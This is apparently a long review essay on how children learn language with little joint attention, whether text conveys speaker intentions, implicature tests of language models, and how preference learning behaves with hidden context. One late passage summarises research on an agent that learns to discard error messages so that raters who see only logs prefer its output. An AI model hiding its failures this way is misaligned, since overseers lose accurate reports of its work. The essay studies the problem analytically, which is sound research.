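*Unexpected bilingualism is surprisingly common among young autistic children* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which Gagnon, Ostrolenk and Mottron interviewed the caregivers of 296 children aged two to six in and around Montreal. Of the 119 autistic children, 38.7% named letters or numbers in a language absent from their surroundings. The rate was 12% among 75 typically developing children and 14.7% among 102 children with other diagnoses, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Caregivers said the children had learned the languages entirely from videos, television and games. The language was usually English,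 which is common in Montreal, though most families in the study spoke French. After allowing for how much English each child heard from other people, the team still found that autistic children were about eight times as likely as typically developing children to use English.

Letter naming is a sensible measure for this group because 53% of the autistic children had very limited speech and many autistic children are fascinated by letters. In *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do with them?*, parents of 14 autistic children said their child's first spoken word was the name of a letter or a word the child had read. But a child can recite "A, B, C" without understanding English sentences, let alone what someone wants when they point at a triangle on the floor.

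The caregivers may also have made mistakes. In *When language surprises*, a podcast from the child mental health association ACAMH, Ostrolenk suggests that the real rate is higher, because parents may not recognize a foreign language in the speech of a child who says very little. But they may also have forgotten, or never known, about a babysitter who counted in English. Gagnon adds that most of the children who used an unexpected language could also use some of the language spoken around them, so the team cannot rule out that social interaction helped.

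Dumont, Belenger and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Unexpected Bilingualism in Autism*, tested whether children like this really know the language. They studied 11 autistic children aged 9 to 16 from French-speaking homes in Belgium who had picked up English from screens. Nine of them took a standard English test on which 100 is average for a child's age. Their average score was 67, and the highest was 100. The group's average on the French version was 74. Their English was well below what is typical for English-speaking children, but not far behind their French, which they heard every day from people who could answer them.

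These children were also unusually quick to learn patterns like those in grammar. In a game, they listened to strings of three made-up words in which the first word predicted the third, while the middle word kept changing. If the first word was "fal", the third was always "nuf". Similarly, in "she often runs", "she" requires the "s" on "runs" despite the word in between. All the children learned the pattern, but the 11 screen learners' responses sped up significantly earlier than those of the other autistic children or the non-autistic children. Dumont and colleagues can't tell whether this ability helped the screen learners learn English or whether years of listening to English sharpened it.

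For most of these children, the screen language was at least partly a second language. A child who has learned from people that words refer to things and that sentences have a structure can apply that knowledge to a video in another language. Similarly, Christopher, an autistic man whom Kissine and colleagues describe as a linguistic savant, already had a first language when he taught himself foreign languages, mostly from written material. According to *Screen language dominance* (Forsblom, Lyberg Åhlander and Sundstedt, 2026), researchers don't yet know whether children can acquire a first language this way.

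Their own case, a girl they call Stella, comes close. She grew up in a Swedish-speaking family in a rural part of Finland, yet from the age of three to five she spoke only English, which she had learned from screens. She then switched entirely to Swedish. At nine, she still did better on tests in English than in Swedish, although she had had no English lessons and a good deal of help with Swedish. But people had talked to her in Swedish throughout her first three years, and she may have learned a lot from them before she said much. Gagnon takes cases of unexpected bilingualism as strong evidence that autistic children can learn language mainly without interaction, but says we don't yet know how much social and non-social input each contribute.

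### Live speakers, recordings and overheard speech

Typically developing infants seem to learn much less from recordings. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003), Mandarin speakers read to American nine-month-olds and played with them over 12 sessions. These infants became better at telling two Mandarin speech sounds apart than infants who had heard only English. Other infants watched or listened to recordings of the same speakers and showed no such improvement.

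In *Skype Me!*, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) taught new verbs to toddlers aged two to two and a half in person, over video chat or with a recording of someone chatting with another child. The toddlers learned from the live teacher and from the video chat but not from the recording, so the screen itself was evidently not the obstacle. It seems to matter that the person on the screen responds to the child, as in the conversational grounding that Clark and Brennan describe.

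These experiments don't necessarily contradict the research on screens and autism, because the amounts of exposure differ greatly. Kuhl and her colleagues gave infants about five hours of Mandarin, while an autistic child may watch the same videos for years with intense interest. Typically developing children may also learn language from screens. Nine of the 75 in the Montreal study named letters or numbers in an unexpected language, and Forsblom and colleagues cite a study in which some children in Swedish preschools used English that they had most likely learned from screens. Interaction may make learning faster and more reliable for most children without being the only way to learn.

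Overheard speech falls between live teaching and recordings, because the speakers are present but not addressing the child. For *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) recorded children under three in a farming community in southern Mexico. Adults and other children spoke directly to each child for less than four minutes an hour on average. The children still reached milestones such as first words and first word combinations at about the same ages as children in Western studies.

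The few minutes of speech addressed to these children each hour add up over a year, and children may learn more from them than from all the speech they overhear. Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow (2012) found some support for this in another Mayan village, where the variety of words that adults addressed to two-year-olds predicted their later vocabulary, but the variety the children overheard did not. Overhearing is still a much richer source than a transcript of the same conversation, because the child can see what the speakers are holding and doing. In the toy experiments by Moll and her colleagues, 14-month-olds failed to use what they had seen two adults share when interpreting a request, but a child might learn what a word means from such a scene before being able to interpret a request that way.

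### Blind children

Children who are born blind can't follow someone's gaze or a finger pointing at something far away, and they usually start talking later than sighted children. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who said the same number of words. The blind children were 32 months old on average, and the sighted children were 24 months old. The eight-month gap is only a rough estimate of the delay, because the sighted children came from a database that covers children up to 30 months old, while the oldest blind child was nearly five.

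Blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", than sighted children with vocabularies of the same size. But they learned some of these words, and the difference largely disappears with age. Campbell and colleagues cite research in which blind and sighted adults gave almost identical judgments of the similarity between visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". Blind people's associations with colors, such as blue with cold and red with hot, also closely resemble those of sighted people. In both groups, researchers could predict these associations from the contexts in which color words occur, the kind of information a language model gets from text.

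Blind children can share attention through touch and sound. A parent can put a child's hand on a toy or shake a rattle, and the child can lean toward it or go still to listen. Cotuk Yucel and Ozdemir (2026), in *Joint Attention and Play Development in Toddlers with Severe Visual Impairment*, tested 17 toddlers who could not perceive light and 20 sighted toddlers. They used toys that made sounds or had interesting textures, and gave blind toddlers credit for turning toward a sound or touch where a sighted toddler would look. The blind toddlers still scored lower in every category of joint attention, from early social responses to directing someone else's attention.

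The researchers matched the two groups on language level, so the blind toddlers had reached the same level as the other group with less joint attention, as measured by the test. The matching does not show whether they needed more time to get there. The test may underestimate how much attention these children share at home. The toddlers played with a researcher, and the team did not count anything a child did after a prompt from the mother, who presumably knew best how to get her child's attention.

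Blind children are therefore better evidence that language can develop without gaze than that it can develop without joint attention. They also show that people can learn a lot about what words mean from how others use them, even words for things the learner will never perceive. Such learning is less help in working out what a pointing finger or an ambiguous "it" refers to, because that can change each time, while the meaning of "blue" is much the same in every conversation.

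### Understanding what people mean

Pragmatic understanding is the ability to work out what a speaker means in a particular situation. Children who learn vocabulary and grammar with little joint attention might acquire it along with the rest of language, or it might depend more heavily on the joint attention they have missed. There is little direct evidence on this question. Kissine and colleagues restricted their review to vocabulary, grammar and the sounds of language. The Montreal team asked about letters and numbers, and the English scores that Dumont and colleagues report are for core language skills.

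*Paradoxical language dominance in a bilingual child with autism spectrum disorder* (2025) describes a child with exceptional skills in a second language, most notably in fluency, pronunciation and vocabulary. It is the first report of this kind to include detailed measures of pragmatics. Pragmatics is not among the strengths listed, which is suggestive, but the report covers only one child.

A few screen learners do not make the basic adjustment of speaking a language the people around them understand. In ACAMH's podcast, Ostrolenk says that some children wanted to use only English in families that did not speak it, which upset parents who were already struggling to communicate with them. Forsblom and colleagues worry that this mismatch may also lead children like Stella to take less part in conversation. But English may have been the only language Stella could speak at three, so these children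 may not have been ignoring what their listeners knew.

Autistic people often have difficulty with pragmatics even when they speak fluently, so knowing vocabulary and grammar doesn't guarantee pragmatic ability. Autism itself affects social communication and could cause both the unusual way of learning and the later trouble with conversation, so we can't conclude that learning from screens or with little joint attention causes the difficulty. Language and social abilities may also develop together. Gagnon mentions a 2012 study by Fountain and colleagues in which autistic children who caught up in language usually improved socially too, though this doesn't show which improvement led to the other.

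Researchers could test this more directly by giving the clean-up and puzzle games from the infant experiments to autistic children who speak well despite little early joint attention. If the children put the triangle where the particular adult who pointed wanted it to go, they would have acquired this kind of understanding in some other way. If they failed, researchers would still have to find out whether the children had missed something while learning language or found this kind of social task hard for other reasons.

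## Arguments and tests on whether text alone conveys intentions

Children who learn English from videos can see what the people on the screen are doing, but a model that learns only from text has just the words. Researchers disagree about whether such a model can learn what people mean. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that it could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

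### The case against text

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and typing messages to each other over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's reply to almost anything. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

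Small talk goes well, but then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar-looking messages. A may well accept this, but only because she assumes that whoever sent it meant something by it. Finally, when an angry bear chases A, she grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus can't help her.

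Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes people use those expressions for. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open, and text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that more text doesn't help a model learn meaning. They compare learning meaning from text to training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and then asking the model for a program's output.

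GPT-2, a leading model at the time, answered A's plea about the bear with "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give much more sensible advice, but this doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument, which covers only systems that learn from form alone. They accept that part of the missing link can come from a dataset that marks which sentences follow from which, or from tests in a code library that pair inputs with expected outputs, at least if the learner is equipped to recognize the tests. Preference learning arguably supplies some of it too, since a rater judges a response by what the writer of the prompt seems to have wanted. The argument therefore applies more to pretraining than to a finished chatbot.

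Bender and Koller also argue that children need joint attention to learn language, and mention Dutch children who watched German television without learning German. The autistic children who learned English from screens are some evidence against this argument, though they had pictures as well as words.

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, proposes that developers who want more human-like AI could learn from the increasingly complex kinds of agent on the evolutionary line to humans. In *The Evolution of Agency* he lists four: goal-directed agents among early vertebrates, intentional agents among early mammals, rational agents among early apes, and agents with shared agency among early humans. Natural agents pursue goals, decide how to reach them and monitor whether their actions are working. Humans also form shared agencies, which they coordinate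 through language.

Language comes late in this sequence, as a tool for creatures that already have goals and can pursue some of them together. Developers of language models start with language and train the model to pursue goals afterward. This reversed order counts against learning intentions from text only if a system must have goals of its own, or share some with others, before it can work out what someone else wants. The finding that 14-month-olds could use an experience only if they had taken part in it fits that premise. But engineers don't have to produce these abilities in the order evolution did.

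### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out. People understand "justice", which has no object they could point to, and "aphid-sized accordion", which picks out nothing. Even "postage stamp" is not tied to any particular kind of object, since a country could make its stamps out of clear glass or put an electronic tag inside the envelope. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

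On this view, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in how the concept relates to others, such as payment and delivery. Philosophers call this its conceptual role, and a model can learn much of it from text. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models learn all of it, and they accept that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. They also say that language models still lack knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words, which is a large concession if the question is whether a model can tell what someone wants.

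Another reply is that speakers can refer to things they have never encountered. People can talk about the mathematician Peano because they belong to a community that has long used his name. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models may inherit reference from the community in much the same way, as *Agentic Large Language Models* reports. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the prevailing view in the philosophy of language is that reference doesn't require direct perception.

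Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that a community's usage doesn't fully determine what a speaker's words mean. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. They argue that language models have no such intentions and that their output is therefore strictly meaningless. The example is also relevant to the separate question of whether models can interpret what people write, because English usage gives "bat" several meanings and a listener has to work out which one Sita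 has in mind.

Both sides describe text as a projection of people's thoughts, like a shadow. Bender and Koller think it is hopeless to reconstruct people's intents from the words alone. Piantadosi and Hill compare the task to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They also cite a mathematical result that the shape of a system with many dimensions can sometimes be recovered from a record of just one dimension.

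They could both be right about different things. Such a reconstruction needs many measurements of the same system. Text contains a great many sentences about stamps that reflect roughly the same concept, but what a parent wanted when she pointed at a backpack one afternoon may be reflected in only one sentence or none.

Writing also often describes who saw, knew and wanted what. Novelists tell readers what a character noticed and wrongly assumed, and people who write to advice columns explain what they wanted and what a relative thought they wanted. Clark and Marshall's stories about the Roxy are only text, yet a reader can work out which film Bob will think Ann means. Bender and Koller could answer that "noticed" and "wanted" are only more words to a system that has never noticed or wanted anything. Arai and Ren (2026) raise a more practical problem in *DRInQ*, which is that text containing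 sarcasm or deception rarely explains how a listener could work out what the speaker meant.

Bender and Koller's argument has two premises: that meaning is a link between words and intentions about the world, and that text doesn't carry enough information to recover this link. The first is partly a choice of definition, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Piantadosi and Hill's argument requires that relations between concepts make up much of meaning, and that text preserves those relations well enough for a model to learn them. They treat the second requirement as an empirical question, and the progress of language models since 2022 has favored their answer. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan and colleagues (2026) ask whether it is a coincidence that these advances came from training on language. They note that the most direct test would be to compare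 networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data.

Even if Piantadosi and Hill are entirely right, and a model understands "get" and "it" as well as any adult does, the model still can't tell which object someone in another room wants when she asks for "it". This is compatible with Bender and Koller's own account of listening, since a listener first works out the conventional meaning of the words, then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to infer the intent.

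### Inference and access in one formula

The rational speech act framework, a family of models in linguistics and psychology, treats a listener as reasoning backward from the speaker's words to what she probably meant:

P(meaning | words, situation) ∝ P(words | meaning, situation) × P(meaning | situation)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two terms on the right for each possible meaning, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The first term is the probability that the speaker would choose these words if she had that meaning in mind. The second term is the probability that she would have that meaning in mind in this situation, before the listener takes her words into account.

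Children reason in a similar way about what people show them. Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, describe experiments in which a teacher who claims to know all about a complicated toy demonstrates only one of its functions. Children then explore the toy less than when someone interrupts the teacher. They seem to infer that the toy does nothing else, because a helpful teacher who knew of other functions would have demonstrated those too.

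In the experiment by Ganea and Saylor, an adult asked infants "Can you get it for me?" Suppose the two objects in view are a ball and a cup, and the adult would use these words 30% of the time whichever one she wanted. A stranger to the scene might think the ball slightly more likely and start from odds of 60:40. Multiplying 0.6 and 0.4 by 0.3 gives 0.18 for the ball and 0.12 for the cup, so the odds stay at 60:40. A partner who has just searched for the ball with her might start from 95:5. The same calculation gives 0.285 and 0.015, so the odds stay at 95:5.

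Any other percentage would also cancel, as long as it was the same for both objects, so the answer depends only on the last term. If the stranger's odds are accurate and he always hands over the ball, he will be wrong 40% of the time, however good he is at inference.

Inference helps when the words fit one object better than the other. Suppose she asks, "Can you throw it to me?", and would say this 80% of the time if she wanted the ball but 10% of the time if she wanted the cup. The stranger's odds that she wants the ball rather than the cup rise from 60:40 to about 92:8. A listener who didn't see why throwing matters would stay at 60:40.

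A listener can be skilled at inference without having access to the situation, or the reverse. Training on more text can make a model better at inference. It can also improve the model's initial guess by teaching it what people usually want, although pooling many people's judgments causes other problems. But it can't teach the model what a particular speaker was looking for a minute ago.

The ball example leaves out that the situation also affects the speaker's choice of words. If the two had been searching for the ball and she now wanted the cup, she would probably say "the cup", since she would expect her partner to think of the ball. Her use of "it" is therefore further evidence that she wants the ball. Someone who had secretly watched the search would also expect her to want the ball. But if she asked him for "it", he could learn less from her choice of word, because she wouldn't know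 he had seen the search. The last term depends on what the listener knows about the situation, while the first term also depends on what the speaker thinks the listener knows.

### Written tests of implied meaning

Researchers test language models on implicature, which is what a speaker implies without stating it. They usually describe a short situation and a remark, then ask the model what the speaker meant. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), GPT-4o chose the most common human interpretation 87% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 33% for GPT-3.5. All five models' scores were multiples of one-thirtieth, so the test was probably small, but the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is large.

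In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o was worse than people at recognizing irony, but it reached human accuracy when the prompt explained a theory of how listeners infer what speakers mean. The same prompts also helped with indirect speech, though less. Apparently the model could do the necessary reasoning but didn't always do it.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 271 items. In one, Bo asks Aya whether they can help with anything, and Aya answers, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks," implying that Bo could help by buying the drinks. The models had to judge whether the implied statement was true or false.

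| Source of the implied meaning | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some", implying "not all" | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Cause and effect in newspaper articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Short invented conversations | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Recorded telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score for "some" is weak evidence that the models interpreted the remark. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every one of these items right when the team removed both the context and the remark and asked only about the implied statement. They could answer from general expectations alone.

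On the telephone conversations, every model except Llama 3.3 70B scored below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be partly because the implied statement was always the right answer, so a model inclined to say "false" to anything the speakers hadn't stated would do worse than chance. The comparison also slightly favors people, because their scores come from the average rating of about five participants, which smooths out individual mistakes.

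Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then added a remark that cancelled the implication. For example, Aya might add, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now." To succeed, a model had to recognize the original implication and then rate it as less likely. People did this on 72% of the telephone items, and the best model, Qwen 3 32B Thinking, did it on 40%. GPT-5.4 almost always gave the same judgment when the added remark was irrelevant (96%), but succeeded on only 32% of items where the remark should have weakened or strengthened the implication. This is a serious weakness because common ground changes with almost every turn of a conversation.

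Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, claims that language models have no stable representation of common ground. Models' trouble with cancelled implications is consistent with this, but a model could represent common ground and still update it poorly. Worden also argues that nobody can construct a workable theory of how a large neural network operates, which would make his claim hard to establish.

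Arai and Ren tested the role of the situation more directly by keeping a question the same and changing only the scene. "Have you done your homework?" is a reprimand when a stern father asks his daughter, who is playing a video game, but when a panicked student asks her classmates, it is closer to a confession that she hasn't done hers. The models chose among five interpretations, most of which would be correct in some other scene.

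On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. Arai and Ren selected these items partly because models and people had disagreed on them, so the gap is probably larger than on a typical sample. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%, though it had also written the scenes. An answer counted as correct if at least four of five annotators had chosen it, which raises the human average. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

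The models often made mistakes by reading too much into a detail. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer. Models picked "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because of the word "confidently". Prompts that guided the models' reasoning about the speaker's intention raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 41% to 73% on the full set, but made little difference to the larger models.

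Indirect requests are also harder for models that have to act on them. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6 on two systems that handle email. Indirect wording lowered performance for every model on both systems, significantly in five of the six cases. GPT-5.6 Terra did best with the original wording, but changes of style and dialect affected it significantly more often than they affected the other two. The indirect versions dropped the request's main verb in 16–40% of cases, which could make the right email harder to find and may explain some of the decline.

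### When nobody describes the situation

Arai and Ren required every scene to contain enough information to settle what the speaker meant, since otherwise there would be no correct answer to score. According to *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026), other recent tests of indirect speech in language models also supply the context as text, and even people can find an indirect remark ambiguous without enough context. In terms of the formula, Arai and Ren's test gives the model the information behind the partner's 95:5 and checks whether the model uses it. A high score is good evidence that the model can infer meaning from a described situation, but it doesn't show what the model would do without the description.

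The person who writes the scene also does some of the listener's work by choosing which details to mention. In another of Arai and Ren's items, a timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The description mentions the window, the draft and the guest's shyness, the details a reader needs to work out that the guest wants the window closed. Someone in the room would have to notice the window and realize that it mattered. People who type requests to a chatbot tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, which can easily include the detail that would settle what they mean.

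How much a model misses depends on the request. In *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) list what a robot has to know to follow ordinary instructions. It needs the conversation history to interpret "the knife" as the one somebody just used to slice the bread, and it needs to know where the person is pointing to interpret "put it over there". A chat transcript usually includes the history but not where the person is pointing.

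Success on a short written test may also not carry over to a long conversation. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that models' success at attributing beliefs and goals to people still depends on the wording of the task. A model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions and then fail to keep to it or to revise it when new evidence arrives.

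Researchers could measure inference and access separately by giving a model the same remark with and without a description of the situation. If a guest sitting in a draft from an open window asks, "Don't you feel cold?", a model that isn't told about the window could sensibly conclude that the guest wants to know whether the listener is cold. The model would be reasoning well but would miss that the guest wants the window closed.

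## What comparisons reveal when the situation is not recorded

The guest sitting in the draft who asks "Don't you feel cold?" would prefer the reply "I'll close the window" to "No, I'm fine." Someone who asked the same question out of concern for a thinly dressed friend might prefer "No, I'm fine." A preference dataset would contain the question, the two replies and each person's choice, but not the window or the thin clothes, so the reward model would have to give each reply a single score for both situations.

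The window is what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context. The paper's examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and the instructions the rater was following. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others.

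### Preference learning as a vote

Let P(a beats b) be the share of judgments in which response a beats response b, pooled over all the situations that raters had in mind. The Borda score of a is

Borda(a) = average of P(a beats b) over all the other responses b

According to the theorem, the fitted reward model scores a above b exactly when Borda(a) is greater than Borda(b).

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses compared equally often. It also assumes the reward model can give each response any score, whereas a real reward model is a neural network in which changing one score shifts others. If one response won every time, its best-fitting score would be infinite, so the proof allows a small penalty on large scores. The theorem does not require raters' choices to follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

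Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the case without the penalty. At the best fit, no small change to any one score would reduce the loss. Taking the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of a shows that this requires

average predicted win rate of a = average observed win rate of a

The right-hand side is the Borda score of a. The left-hand side rises whenever the fitted score of a rises. If each response also counts as tying with itself, which doesn't affect the order, all the responses face the same set of opponents. A response with a higher Borda score must then have a higher fitted score.

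Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that it correctly describes people's choices. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that direct preference optimization also follows Borda count.

### The ball, the cup and the question

Suppose many people say "Can you get it for me?" to an assistant that can see a ball and a cup. The request depends on a shared situation, but the assistant doesn't know what each person has been doing. Of these people, 60% want the ball and 40% want the cup. Each person compares three responses and ranks the object they want first, the question "Which one?" second and the other object last.

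Fetching the ball beats each of the other responses in 60% of comparisons, and asking beats fetching the cup in 60%. The table also gives the average value of each response, assuming that the right object is worth 1 to the speaker, a question 0.8 and the wrong object 0.

| Response | Borda score | Fitted Bradley–Terry score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ball | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
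| Ask "Which one?" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fetch the cup | 0.4 | −0.27 | 0.4 |

The fitted scores predict that the ball beats asking 57% of the time and the cup 63% of the time, but the true figure is 60% for both. No other scores would match the votes exactly, because the ball's lead over the cup has to equal its lead over asking plus asking's lead over the cup. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the formula can't match the data, fitting finds the closest possible match, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. The average for the ball is still 60%, as the proof implies.

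These small differences in score can have a large effect on behavior. In the reinforcement learning step, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the three responses start out equally likely, the assistant fetches the ball about 43% of the time when β is 1 and about 93% of the time when β is 0.1. With a weak enough penalty, it almost always fetches the ball, which fails the 40% of speakers who wanted the cup.

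Asking would be better on average, at 0.8 against 0.6, but the rankings don't record those amounts. If people found the question more annoying, so that it was worth only 0.5 to them, fetching the ball would be best, but their rankings would be the same. A method that learns only from the rankings has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result with an even simpler case. One response is always worth 0. In one world, the other response is worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the rest, and in another world it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. People split 50:50 between the responses in both worlds, but the second response is better on average only in the first world.

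Asking is at a particular disadvantage because it is nobody's first choice. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a similar example, in which one strategy has the highest total utility but is not the best for any single query. That strategy loses under Borda count, 3 points to 4.

People can also change the outcome by misreporting what they want, a known weakness of Borda count. If all the cup speakers pretended to like the question best and the cup second, the question would score 0.7 and beat the ball. They would then get a response worth 0.8 to them instead of one worth nothing.

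### When the outcome changes

Borda count doesn't always work against asking. Suppose there is also a book, and a third of speakers want each object. Asking now beats each object two times out of three, so its Borda score is 0.67. Each object beats asking a third of the time and wins half the time against each of the other objects, so its score is 0.44. An object would outscore asking only if more than 60% of speakers wanted it, compared with more than 50% when there are two objects.

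With three objects, the model could also ask too many questions. Even if a question is worth only 0.1, slightly more than fetching the wrong object, asking still wins the vote, although fetching any one of the objects would be worth 0.33 on average. Shirali and colleagues describe a similar case in which one group strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Borda count favors medium length, though long and short summaries are both better on average.

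The result also depends on which responses raters compare. Suppose 55% want the ball and the rest are evenly split between the cup and the book. If all four responses appear equally often, the question wins. But developers usually generate the candidates with a language model, which may rarely produce the less popular objects. If nine in ten candidates are either the ball or the question, in equal numbers, the ball wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues note that paraphrases can have a similar effect, because several versions of one answer count as several candidates.

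Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different political groups favored each answer, then varied how often each answer appeared in the simulated comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions, and it changed the top answer for 136 of them. These figures are rough because the estimates of preference strength rely on a model of how people choose.

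Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example with 55% for the ball, the ball would win all three of its contests and come first, even if all four responses appeared equally often.

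Hidden context can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks responses by their average value if hidden context makes the value of every response vary independently and in the same way. This condition would hold if raters were equally careless about everything. It fails in the ball and cup example because fetching the ball is worth 1 or 0 depending on the situation, while asking is always worth 0.8.

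Recording the situation would solve the problem. Suppose the data showed which object each speaker had been using, and that this was always the one they wanted. The same request would then be a different prompt after a ball game than after tea, and the ball would win every comparison in the first case and the cup in the second. The assistant would need the same information in use, or it would have to guess.

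Recording how strongly people prefer one response to another also helps. Ball speakers prefer getting the ball without a question by 0.2, while cup speakers prefer a question to getting the ball by 0.8. Averaged over all speakers, asking is better by 0.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting scores to reported values by least squares recovers the average value of each response, even with hidden context.

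In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) had five labelers state how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers said this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing between the responses. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices.

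An algorithm that uses only people's choices provably can't always find the best model, even when everyone has the same preferences. Improving one answer may make another worse, and choices don't show which matters more, because correcting dangerous medical advice and improving the wording both count simply as wins. If people also state how much they prefer an answer, enough data removes this obstacle in theory.

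However, nobody actually paid, so the stated amounts may differ from what people would give up. Whitfill and Slocum also rescaled each labeler's amounts to have the same spread, so a labeler who cared more about everything would get no extra weight. For requests that depend on a shared situation, the bigger problem is that the labelers were reading other people's conversations, so they could judge only how much an improvement seemed to matter, not how much it had mattered to the person who asked.

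### Raters who see too little

In the ball example, the raters are the speakers, so they know which object they wanted. Hired labelers, like those who worked for Ouyang and colleagues, often have no more information about the situation than the model does. This can help, because a labeler who knows that 60% of people want the ball, and who weighs the outcomes, will prefer asking to fetching either object. If all the labelers think this way, asking wins every comparison.

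But labelers might picture the most likely scene and judge the responses as if it were real. They would then all choose the ball, although that is wrong for 40% of speakers. The same labels can therefore mean different things depending on what the labelers believed about the situation.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters with incomplete information. In one example, an agent installs software and can discard error messages, while the rater sees only a log. If a package is missing from the log, a trusting rater assumes the agent never tried to install it, and prefers that log to one that shows a failure. Training therefore rewards the agent for hiding its errors.

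This is the reverse of the ball-and-cup problem, in which the speakers know what they wanted and the learner doesn't. Lang and colleagues assume that the learner can see everything but the rater can't. They describe the work of Siththaranjan and colleagues as complementary to theirs. With hired labelers, both problems can occur at once.

Lang and colleagues also work out when a learner can recover what the raters really value. The learner has to know what raters believe given what they saw. In their notation, the matrix B lists, for each thing a rater might see, the probability that the rater assigns to each sequence of events that could have produced it. The rater then judges by the average value over those possibilities. Even with unlimited comparisons and a correct B, the learner can recover the true values, up to an added constant, only if

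ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

ker B contains every change to the values that averages to zero under all the raters' beliefs. im Γ contains the changes that are possible if values are sums of rewards for individual states of the world. If a nonzero change is in both sets, the true values and the changed ones lead to the same judgments, so the learner can't tell them apart.

In the ball example, suppose every labeler thinks there is a 60% chance that the speaker wants the ball. If the value of fetching it rises by 2 for speakers who want it and falls by 3 for speakers who don't, the expected value stays the same, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3, and every labeler would judge exactly as before. To separate the two values, a developer would need labelers with different beliefs, and could create that difference by, for instance, telling some of them about a ball game.

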